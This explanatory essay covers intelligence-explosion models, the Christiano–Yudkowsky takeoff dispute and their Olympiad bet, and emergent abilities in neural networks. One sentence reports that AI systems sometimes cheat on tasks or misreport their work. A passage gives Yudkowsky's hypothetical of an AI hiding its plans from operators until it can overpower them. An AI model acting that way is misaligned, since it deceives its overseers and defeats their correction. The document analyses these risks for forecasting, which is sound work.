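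He begins with a general growth law, dA/dt = f(A), in which f can be any positive function. The time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is the sum of the times needed for each small step:

t\* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

The model blows up only if this sum is finite. The sum equals 1/A₀ for f = A², but it is infinite for f = A and for f = A log A, which produces the double exponential described earlier. Ord suggests that A log A might arise if there are A researchers and each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from each other. In continuous models, only a narrow range of functions f gives faster-than-exponential growth without a blow-up, since A(log A)² is already enough to cause one.

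In practice, an AI system has to exist before it can help build its successor, so improvement comes in rounds. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If the generation time is fixed, A can't become infinite by any given date, however much each round adds, because only finitely many rounds fit before then. This is why the stepped version of the doomsday curve stayed finite. Ord identifies that kind of growth as a double exponential.

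For a blow-up in this setting, Ord proves that two conditions are necessary and together sufficient:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … must have a finite sum, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. He names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes.
- A must grow without limit over those rounds.

Exceeding one condition can't make up for missing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time has no limit, so A doesn't blow up even if each round multiplies it by 2^A. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, the total time is finite, and A blows up even if the nth round adds only 1/n to it, because the sum of those additions has no upper limit. Solomonoff's example meets both conditions, since each doubling of speed halves the length of the next round.

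Shrinking doubling times do not make A infinite in finite time if generation times stay fixed. If each generation takes a year but multiplies A by a larger factor than the last, the doubling time falls towards zero, but A remains finite on every date.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades, and improving a model's main training run takes months. Engineers can revise the software around a model in seconds, but he expects those improvements to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. Companies might shorten generation times by repeatedly improving the same model after training, or by training more efficiently, but nobody knows how far either approach can go.

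If generation times reach a minimum, Ord expects growth to go through several stages. It starts as an exponential at the pace of human research. As AI takes over and the generations get shorter, the growth rate rises. Once the generations can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off at some ceiling. A hyperbola might fit the second stage quite well and still give a meaningless date for the blow-up.

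Progress can still be fast without the blow-up. Li and colleagues, whose proof about fixed lags came up in the discussion of the doomsday equation, also consider a three-month delay before new software joins the research, with r at 1.39. They calculate that the number of doublings achieved eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Ord adds that running human research at ten times its normal speed would bring a decade of progress every year, even if the shape of the curve didn't change.

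### Whether anyone could see it coming

Rising growth rates do not guarantee a blow-up, though an observer inside the process would probably see them and might conclude that one was on the way. Ord gives the example of a measure of AI that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the measure follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It grows about 1,300-fold in the first year but never becomes infinite.

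Better data over a limited period could neither confirm nor rule out a blow-up without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, because a blow-up depends on how the loop behaves over its whole future course. In the two schedules of generation times above, the first million rounds take 14.4 years under 1/n and 13.5 years under 1/n^1.01. These histories look much alike, but A blows up after about 100 years on the second schedule and never does on the first. Ord still counts a measured r above 1 as some evidence for a blow-up, and he suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times.

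The choice of scale adds to the difficulty. In 2018 the computer scientist Edward Felten argued against the singularity by noting that the ratings of the best chess programs had risen in a roughly straight line for decades, even though the computers running them had improved exponentially. But that straight line depends on the logarithmic rating scale, as Ord's earlier point about chess showed. Chess is also weak evidence about the self-improvement loop, since a chess program's skill doesn't help anyone write the next one.

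Whether there is a blow-up depends less on the choice of scale. If A goes to infinity on some date, so does log A, so people using either scale would agree on the date. They could still disagree about whether growth before then was faster than exponential. The choice of measure does matter when one has a maximum and the other doesn't. For example, a system's average time between mistakes can go to infinity while its accuracy only reaches 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, a measure covered later, has a similar weakness.

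Li and colleagues ask how soon an observer could recognise acceleration under ideal conditions. They take λ, β and the 4.5-month doubling time from Chan and colleagues. If progress is smooth and starts at that rate, the model blows up in 16.65 months. The table above gives 19 months because it assumes the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months, whereas in the smooth model progress accelerates during that doubling, which takes only 3.9 months. They then let improvements, or "ideas", arrive at random moments, each multiplying A by the same factor. The chance of an idea arriving rises with A. Whether this model blows up still depends only on whether r is above 1, but randomness turns the single date into a distribution.

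The observer in their test sees every idea arrive and must decide once whether ideas are coming at a constant rate or an accelerating one. For an error rate of 5%, the number of ideas needed is approximately

n = (12 × 1.645²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3)

where 1.645 is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time, and ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate after each idea. If each idea improves A by 10%, then ℓ = 0.39 × ln 1.1 = 0.0372. The top of the fraction is 3.19 and the bottom is 0.111, which gives about 29 ideas. The formula is an approximation for small ℓ, and the exact minimum is 30.

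| Improvement per idea | Blow-up, 5% to 95% range | Ideas needed | Average time of decision | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5–17.9 months | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 13.4–21.0 months | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9.7–31.9 months | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 6.9–57.0 months | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

If progress consists of many small steps, most of the time still remains when the acceleration becomes clear, but if it consists of a few breakthroughs, the warning comes very late. The date also doesn't become easier to predict, relative to the time remaining, as it gets closer. If each idea doubles A, the standard deviation of the remaining time is always 37% of its average, whether that average is a year or a week.

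A real observer would do worse than the one in the test, who knows the starting rate and exactly how much each idea should speed up the next, and can recognise an idea on sight. Li and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. OpenAI withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. Counting manuscripts, model releases or experiments isn't the same as counting ideas that work.

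Uncertainty about r also matters more than the randomness. Li and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to one of Ho and Whitfill's intervals, 0.73 to 2.09, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median time to a blow-up is 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average time is infinite because values of r barely above 1 lead to extremely long waits. Li and colleagues do not present any of these times as forecasts of real AI development. They leave out limits on compute and data, and the size of an idea has no direct, measurable counterpart.

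In a rough calculation with their model, permanently assigning half of a company's AI researchers to other work, such as safety, would delay the smooth blow-up from 17 months to about 44 but not prevent it. The blow-up would become exponential growth only if the share assigned elsewhere kept rising, to 47% once A had grown tenfold and 85% once it had grown a thousandfold.

### How strong the loop is now

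AI already helps with AI research, but an intelligence explosion would require it to contribute enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers. *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues (July 2026), examines whether it does. Chan and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that productivity gains haven't yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

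The companies' own figures show automation spreading quickly. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% to 26% in roughly the six months to August 2026. Anthropic says it used its own models to make those ratings. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Li and colleagues point out that this measures running time and is weak evidence of how much useful research the agents did. OpenAI was also using more compute over the same period, and people were still steering the work.

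Other evidence on research ability is mixed. One automated system produced ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done, and code that passes a standard benchmark may not be good enough for a real project.

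None of these figures is an estimate of r, and they are poor guides even to how much AI could speed up research today. In Tadepalli's formula, automating 26% of research tasks would allow research output to rise at most 2.2-fold, while automating 80% would allow about a 60-fold rise. Neither of Anthropic's percentages measures the share of tasks as he defines it, and a forecaster's choice between them would determine the result. A better estimate of r would need figures on how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such data.

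## The dispute over gradual and sudden takeoff

The equations of an intelligence explosion do not specify what the world would look like shortly before one. Paul Christiano expects weaker AI to have transformed the economy by then. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, expects an economy much like today's until one system crosses a threshold and surpasses everyone else. They met on a chat server on 14 September 2021 to work out why they disagreed. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of the exchange, presents Christiano's view as a continuous ramp in investment and capability, and Yudkowsky's as a "phase change". Their dispute therefore tests whether a takeoff model and a phase-transition model give different forecasts.

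Yudkowsky had argued a similar case against Robin Hanson in 2008, as Alexander recalls in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson thought an AI revolution would unfold gradually, like the agricultural and industrial ones. Christiano's "slow" takeoff is much faster, changing the world beyond recognition over a few years.

### A worse version comes first

Christiano argued in a 2018 essay that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already be worth a fortune. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could have raised half as much, trained an AI able to transform the world but not take it over, and earned enormous profits for six months. If many companies are looking for such opportunities, they will take the early ones first,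 and AI's effects will build up in steps.

The step from ape to human looks like a counterexample to gradual takeoff. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours but have never come close to making a spaceship. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the ability to make technology, so there was no reason for that ability to rise smoothly, whereas engineers will select AI directly for usefulness. AI Impacts found that most jumps were in single features of a product, which fits his reply.

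### The nuclear pile and the missing piece

Yudkowsky accepts that a worse version of a technology nearly always comes first, but denies that having 95% of the technology must bring even 10% of the effect. He argues that one missing piece can keep a whole system useless. No company had most of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value, and the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% more slowly. He takes humans as proof that a small change to a brain can open up a huge range of abilities at once, regardless of what evolution was selecting for.

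He compares self-improvement to a nuclear pile, a stack of uranium and graphite in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous one. Over 10,000 generations, a burst of neutrons shrinks to one 22,000th of its size at k = 0.999 but grows 22,000-fold at k = 1.001. By analogy, an AI that is mediocre at improving itself might precede one that is great at it by a month, or an hour.

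The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction supports a sudden change in output, but it also shows how people can predict one. Below k = 1, each stray neutron starts a chain that totals 1/(1 − k) neutrons on average, the same formula as for the average cluster size in the random network. The total is 10 at k = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago counted neutrons as they stacked the first pile, and calculated in advance which layer would make it critical. The corresponding threshold for automated research is r = 1, but no one can measure r as well as Fermi's team could measure neutrons.

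Yudkowsky also expected thresholds in how AI affects the world. An AI that can hide only 95% of its plans from its operators has reason to wait until it can hide all of them before acting. Regulation would hold back the economic effects of weaker systems, since designing a vaccine in an hour saves little time if approval takes a year. He therefore expected world output to stay near its usual trend until an AI powerful enough to ignore the rules killed everyone. Christiano expected deployment to get faster as AI improved, with an intermediate stage before AI became that powerful.

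Christiano's argument seems stronger for products that companies already compete to improve, while Yudkowsky's seems stronger for abilities that are worth little until they are complete. Both kinds exist, and neither could show in advance which kind general intelligence is.

### Four years before one

Under Christiano's proposed test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four years have to end before the one year begins, because otherwise a four-year interval could meet the condition just by including the one-year doubling. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% now.

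Tom Davidson, a researcher then at Open Philanthropy, restates the test in his *Takeoff speeds report* as the ratio of each doubling time to the next. In 2017 Christiano's best guess was that each doubling would take about half as long as the one before, a ratio of 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast. In Davidson's historical table, the four doublings of world output between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3, and every later ratio was below 2. He expects a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 during the transition to advanced AI, but thinks there is more than a 20% chance of a ratio above 8.

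The test can also be stated in terms of the growth law. With growth exponent p, each doubling takes 2^(p − 1) times as long as the next. The doubling that ends just as the first one-year doubling begins therefore takes 2^(p − 1) years, and output passes if

2^(p − 1) ≤ 4, so p ≤ 3

Slow takeoff in this sense includes the doomsday hyperbola and some considerably steeper curves. But starting from growth of 3% a year, a curve with p = 3 takes 15 years to reach its first one-year doubling, and a curve with p = 2 takes 31. Anyone who expects output to double within a single year by the early 2030s therefore expects growth to depart from every curve of this form that counts as slow takeoff.

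Christiano's test measures AI's effect on the economy, which may lag far behind its abilities. Davidson calls economic output a lagging indicator and credits Daniel Kokotajlo with a similar criticism. An AI could improve smoothly for years and reach superhuman level while regulators and slow-moving firms kept it out of most jobs. If it then transformed the economy within months, the takeoff would count as fast under the test, despite the AI's smooth improvement.

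### Looking for a bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find events to which they would give clearly different odds. Yudkowsky named some that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion being spent on training a single AI model, and the four-year doubling. Christiano didn't expect the first two either, at least before the dangerous period arrived, but he was willing to bet on fast growth.

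Paying Yudkowsky if he won the bet would be difficult, because he would win only as the world was ending. Christiano suggested paying him once a four-year doubling had clearly become impossible, for instance if output grew 50% in one year after growing less than 10% the year before. Even then, Yudkowsky would have little time to use the money.

Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on a bet about mathematics, staking reputation instead of money. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students attempt six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the odds. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano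 also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, for which Yudkowsky stated no figure.

In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano wrote that he first put the chance of gold below 4%, then raised his estimate after looking at real problems and medal thresholds. Some years have easy problems, and an AI could win gold at any of four contests.

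On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold level at the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model had worked without tools or internet and that the method wasn't specific to the contest. Google DeepMind announced a gold-level result two days later. Both systems solved five problems and failed on the sixth. After some argument over the terms of the bet, Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

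### How much one result should count

By Bayes' rule, an event multiplies the odds between two forecasters by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Here the ratio is 16/8 = 2, or one bit of evidence. Someone who had trusted both men equally should raise Yudkowsky's share of that trust from 50% to 67%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84 in Christiano's favour, raising his share only to 52%. Reaching 95% from an even start would take five independent wins like the one in 2025.

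Those figures compare the two men as forecasters of the contest. The result should shift confidence in their theories of takeoff by less, because most of the gap between 8% and 16% may have come from different hunches about mathematics. If only a quarter of the gap came from their theories, the probabilities might be 11% and 13%, and someone who had considered the two theories equally likely would raise the winner's from 50% to 54%. One commenter on the bet suggested multiplying the odds by about 1.05, which would raise it to 51%. Christiano agreed that a small update was reasonable, since neither man had thought about the question for long.

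He had written that a gold medal would cause a larger update in his own views, raising his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50% and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. He had put the probability of a gold medal at 8%, so his hard-takeoff figures imply that he gave it a 13% chance if a hard takeoff was coming and 6% if not. He also said in advance that he would update less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems, and it did fail to solve them.

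The bet was a weak test of whether progress is smooth where many people compete. Christiano noted at the time that few had invested in automated theorem proving and that there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. By 2025 the leading companies were putting far more effort into mathematical reasoning. The result that won Yudkowsky the bet came a year after a weaker one in 2024, when a Google DeepMind system reached silver standard but took longer than contestants are allowed.

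### Davidson's three-year takeoff

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) replaced the general argument with a model. He measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. AI could "readily" automate a task if firms could profitably make the change within a year by giving it priority, and if there were enough computers to run all the AI workers.

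The central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used in the largest training run multiplied by the quality of the software. Davidson's best guess is that training an AI for all tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one for 20% of them, but anything from 10 times to 100 million times seems plausible to him. The evidence is weak. For example, the language model GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that about two more steps of that size would cross the gap. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest a gap of only about 100 times.

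He then calculates how fast companies would cross the gap by spending more money, buying better chips and writing better software. All three speed up as AI takes over more research tasks. If AI automates a fraction x of tasks, output rises by a factor between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³, so automating half of them multiplies output by between two and eight. The upper limit matches Tadepalli's formula with σ = 2/3.

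| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple model, no help from AI | 8 |
| Fuller model, no help from AI | 12 |
| Fuller model, with AI automation | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | 2.9 (80% range 0.8–12.5) |
| Same, with easier training | 1.7 (80% range 0.5–6.1) |
| Davidson's own judgment | 3 (80% range 0.3–20) |

An online *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a slightly different median of 3.6 years. That difference is trivial beside the ranges.

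The total compute needed to train human-level AI affects the length of takeoff most, followed by the size of the gap. If the total is low, the gap can't be very wide, and companies can still multiply their spending quickly. Lowering the median requirement 100,000-fold cuts the median takeoff to 1.7 years, as in the table, and brings full automation forward from 2043 to about 2034. The next most important inputs are how much progress slows when researchers work in parallel and how strongly software responds to research. Together, these two resemble the exponents behind r.

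For a fixed training requirement, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings full automation sooner, because useful weaker systems arrive earlier and help with the research. Christiano had made the same point when he said that a slower takeoff means faster progress.

Davidson presents his results partly as a reply to Christiano, arguing that progress can be continuous and still very fast. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares this with skiing down Mount Everest, where a continuous slope is no comfort. In the simulations, the median doubling time for world output falls from 8.4 years, five years before full automation, to 2.4 years at two years before and 0.7 years at one year before. A rough interpolation suggests that output grows by a factor of about 1.8 in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so Davidson's smooth takeoff narrowly fails Christiano's test. This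 result is only approximate, because the medians come from different simulations and Davidson thinks the growth rates are too high, since he left out delays in deploying AI.

Davidson's model can't be used to settle the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because it assumes that capability rises continuously with research and compute. Davidson adds the chance of a jump by hand. He puts about 6% on a discontinuity of more than ten years of progress around human level, and mostly for that reason raises the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year by about ten percentage points. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view of the missing piece would reject both figures as far too low, and the simulations couldn't prove them wrong.

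### Later models

Davidson assumed a path for investment, with spending rising quickly once the world "wakes up" to AI's potential. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), investment responds to the economy within the model, and rapid expansion is costly. *GATE* combines this with a compute-based model of AI development and a model of which tasks AI automates. This makes it better suited to studying Christiano's test, because AI's effect on output depends on how fast firms can build chip factories and data centres as well as on how capable the AI is. Epoch offers the model as a sandbox in which users choose their own parameters and policies, so its results depend on those choices.

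The research group Forethought has focused on what happens once AI can do AI research. Its paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates the software loop on a fixed stock of computers. One of the simulation's three main inputs is how much software progress speeds up when companies first deploy the automated researchers. If that initial speed-up is large, the pace of research would change suddenly even if all earlier AI systems had improved smoothly.

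Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes an intelligence explosion from the technology and industrial explosions that might follow it. This distinction helps with the older dispute because Christiano's test mainly concerns the industrial explosion, while Yudkowsky uses the nuclear pile as an analogy for the intelligence explosion. The two explosions could happen at quite different speeds.

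Forecasters still disagree about how much partly automated research speeds up AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did. A significant reason is that the group had become less optimistic about speed-ups before full automation. If these are smaller, more of the acceleration comes afterwards, which brings the forecast closer to Yudkowsky's view of a sudden takeoff.

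### The record since 2021

Christiano can cite competition among many companies, investment that has risen every year, and the wide use of imperfect AI before anyone has built a system that surpasses humans at everything. AI has also been helping with AI research for well over a month without causing an intelligence explosion, and at Anthropic its share of the work has risen over half a year. This counts against Yudkowsky's suggestion that mediocre self-improvement might come only a month or an hour before great self-improvement. The evidence is modest, because he never claimed that AI would be useless until takeoff, and in his analogy of a nuclear pile, neutrons also multiply before the pile becomes critical.

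Yudkowsky had expected impressive AI systems to leave economic output nearly unchanged. He can cite the Olympiad in support of his view, along with a world economy still growing at about 3% a year while AI does things most people in 2021 thought were far off. But Christiano never said output would surge at the present level of capability. In Davidson's framework, AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, and nobody has shown that today's systems can automate that much.

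Yudkowsky and Christiano can both cite this record as support because their models mostly agree about the years before the threshold. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that, whatever happened, people would afterwards find earlier systems that seemed to lead up to the final one. Christiano thought evidence usually weakens a worldview a little at a time and seldom refutes it. Neither attitude is unreasonable, but together they leave few observations before the end of the process that either man would accept as proving him wrong.

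Four years of growth averaging 19% would be strong evidence for Christiano's forecast, and people would see it while they could still act on it. Equally strong evidence for Yudkowsky's forecast can't appear until the sudden change has happened. Before then, the best evidence for it would be AI taking over most research while output stayed on its old trend, though output might stay on trend only because firms and regulators were slow.

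## Sudden changes inside neural networks

Christiano and Yudkowsky had almost no way to test for a threshold before the world crossed it. But researchers who study individual neural networks can train the same network many times, measure it throughout training, and see whether an ability appears gradually or all at once.

### A threshold predicted in 1987

In 1987 the physicists Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg predicted that AI systems would change suddenly once their connectivity passed a critical value. They studied spreading activation, a model of memory in which an active idea activates the ideas linked to it. According to *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023), they analysed this process on random graphs, like the random network described earlier. Activity can spread through much of such a graph only if each active node activates more than one other on average. Huberman and Hogg thought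 such thresholds depended little on local details, so they expected them in highly connected neural networks and in AI systems with perhaps millions of processors.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that their work concerned symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit rules and symbols, not deep learning. Chover (1987), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, showed that infinite arrays of model neurons must have phase transitions but that finite ones may have none in the strict sense. A finite array's temporary behaviour can still change distinctly as a parameter passes a critical value. Since every real network is finite, researchers today use "phase transition" in this looser sense.

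Huberman and Hogg gave no date for their predicted transition and did not estimate the critical connectivity of any real system. Later researchers borrowed their term "phase transition" but varied the network's size or length of training rather than its connectivity. This later work supports the general idea that large AI systems have thresholds, but it does not test the original prediction.

### Abilities that appear with size

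In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) describe some abilities of language models as phase transitions, citing Huberman and Hogg. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Their control parameter is either training compute, the number of calculations used in training, or the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Most of the tests use prompts that begin with a few solved examples.

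On a test of short arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute. The score then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² calculations. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much compute for the same test. Wei and colleagues list many such thresholds, including these:

| Task | Model family | Training calculations | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 40 million |
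| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

GPT-3 failed the test in the last row even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be to blame, and proposed a different kind of model. This diagnosis was mistaken, since Google's PaLM later passed the test by being larger, with no major change of design.

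These thresholds are much less exact than they look in the table. Each model family has only a few sizes, and PaLM's two largest models differ about tenfold in training compute, so the ability could have appeared anywhere in that gap or improved gradually across it. The thresholds also move. Wei and colleagues expect better training data to lower them, and mention that another team soon got smaller models of a different type to follow instructions. Physicists can calculate how much water's boiling point falls as pressure drops, but nobody has a comparable rule for language models.

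### How scoring can make a leap

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has L steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent. The chance of getting the whole task right is

success = p^L

With ten steps, steady improvement on each step produces this:

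| Accuracy on each step | Whole task right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

As accuracy per step rises from 80% to 95%, success on a whole ten-step task rises from 11% to 60%. Someone who counted wrong steps would see an ordinary improvement. Small tests make the change look even more sudden. A model that gets half the steps right completes about one task in a thousand, so on a test of 100 tasks it will score zero about nine times out of ten and seem to lack the ability altogether.

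Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. The sharp rise became smooth when they counted the wrong digits in each answer. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that produced many of the claimed cases. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under two measures, one requiring an exact match with the right answer and the other giving a point only if the model rates the correct option highest. The researchers also created a leap in networks that reconstruct images by counting only the images whose error fell below a cut-off they had chosen.

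Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six tasks, they found that small models were already giving more probability to the correct answer while their scores stayed flat. They thought this explanation was incomplete because jumps also occur on multiple-choice questions, where there are no steps to multiply. But multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. If the probability of the correct option rises from 24% to 26% while the most likely wrong option stays at 25%, the score for that question goes from zero to one.

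The scoring argument explains the arithmetic cases well, including why sums with one or two more digits needed 13 times as much compute. The leaps still matter, because a person who needs a correct total gains little from an answer with one wrong digit. The argument is mostly good news for forecasters, who can calculate when the leap will come if they know the error rate per step. When that error rate ε is small, the chance of completing a task of L steps is close to e^(−Lε). It reaches one half when ε is about 0.7/L, which is 7% for a ten-step task and 0.7% for a hundred-step one.

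The same arithmetic limits how sudden such a leap can be. If the error rate halves with every tenfold increase in compute, going from 11% to 60% takes a hundredfold increase. The formula is only a rough guide for current systems, because real errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, and a system that checks its own work can recover from a wrong step.

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute only some of the previously reported jumps to scoring, and they say language models may still have emergent abilities. Researchers who looked inside networks during training found a different kind of evidence.

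### Induction heads

A transformer contains many attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next one. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If the text contains token A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. One records at each position which token came just before it. The other uses that record to find the token that followed the earlier A and copies it.

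"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training. Early on, every model with more than one layer had a short period when induction heads formed and the model became much better at learning from its context. The researchers measured this by comparing how well a model predicted the 500th and 50th tokens of a passage. Most of the advantage of having more text to draw on appeared during that period, which appears only as a bump in the overall training curve.

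They also tested whether the heads caused the improvement. When they changed the network's design so that induction heads could form at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. They also switched off heads one at a time in more than 50,000 trials, and found that removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced learning from context. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational, and they described the case that induction heads account for most such learning as circumstantial. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a later study of small transformers, also found that the sudden fall in error coincided with the formation of these circuits.

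Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured the same change in Pythia, a family of public language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. After about 1.1 billion tokens, the models predicted a random sequence practically no better the second time it appeared. At the next saved copy, after 2.1 billion, their advantage on the repeat was 9.7 nats (units of log probability), which makes the right token about 16,000 times more likely. The saved copies don't show how abrupt the change was within that interval, which is about 0.3% of the training run.

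Olsson and colleagues' finding differs from Wei's in that the control parameter is the amount of training, and the change happens early in training in both small and large models. Someone planning a larger model would therefore have correctly expected it to acquire induction heads.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found that a network's accuracy on unseen problems can jump long after it seems to have finished learning. They trained a small transformer on half of the roughly 9,300 possible division problems in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 96 like the hours on a clock, and tested it on the other half. They presented each number as a meaningless symbol. The network memorised almost all the training answers in under 1,000 steps, but it showed very little ability on the unseen problems until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect on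 them only near step 1,000,000. They called this late generalisation "grokking".

The best-known chart of this result has a logarithmic time axis, which makes the rise look abrupt. Accuracy climbs from about step 100,000 to nearly step 1,000,000, so the climb would fill most of the chart on a linear axis. The long delay is real, but how sudden the rise looks depends partly on the axis, as it did in Kurzweil's countdown chart.

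The delay also depends on the set-up. In another of the team's tasks, near the smallest training sets that worked, removing one percentage point of the data increased the typical time to generalise by 40 to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would multiply it by between five and eight. With plenty of data, performance on seen and unseen problems rose more or less together. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced grokking to the overall magnitude of the network's parameters. They induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. Forecasters should therefore not expect every large model to show new abilities after a long plateau.

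In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that had grokked modular addition. It had learned to add using trigonometry, in effect by rotating around a circle. They measured this mechanism directly and found that it had developed gradually while the network's score on unseen problems stayed flat. The score jumped only later, as the network lost its memorised answers. Howe credits this study and an earlier one by Boaz Barak and colleagues with establishing this "hidden progress".

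Gradual internal change beneath a sudden jump in a network's score fits the phase-transition model, and it gives forecasters something else to measure. But Nanda's team had to work out the finished mechanism before they could look for its beginnings, and nobody can do that for an ability no network has yet acquired. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, also warns that changes inside a network and changes in its performance need not be simultaneous or equally abrupt.

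### Jumps that survive a change of measure

Researchers still disagree about how much of emergence is real. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that its suddenness is contested, while the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that abilities can emerge suddenly under continuous measures. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues used a continuous measure, the probability that models gave to correct answers, and still found emergence on MMLU and a test of common sense.

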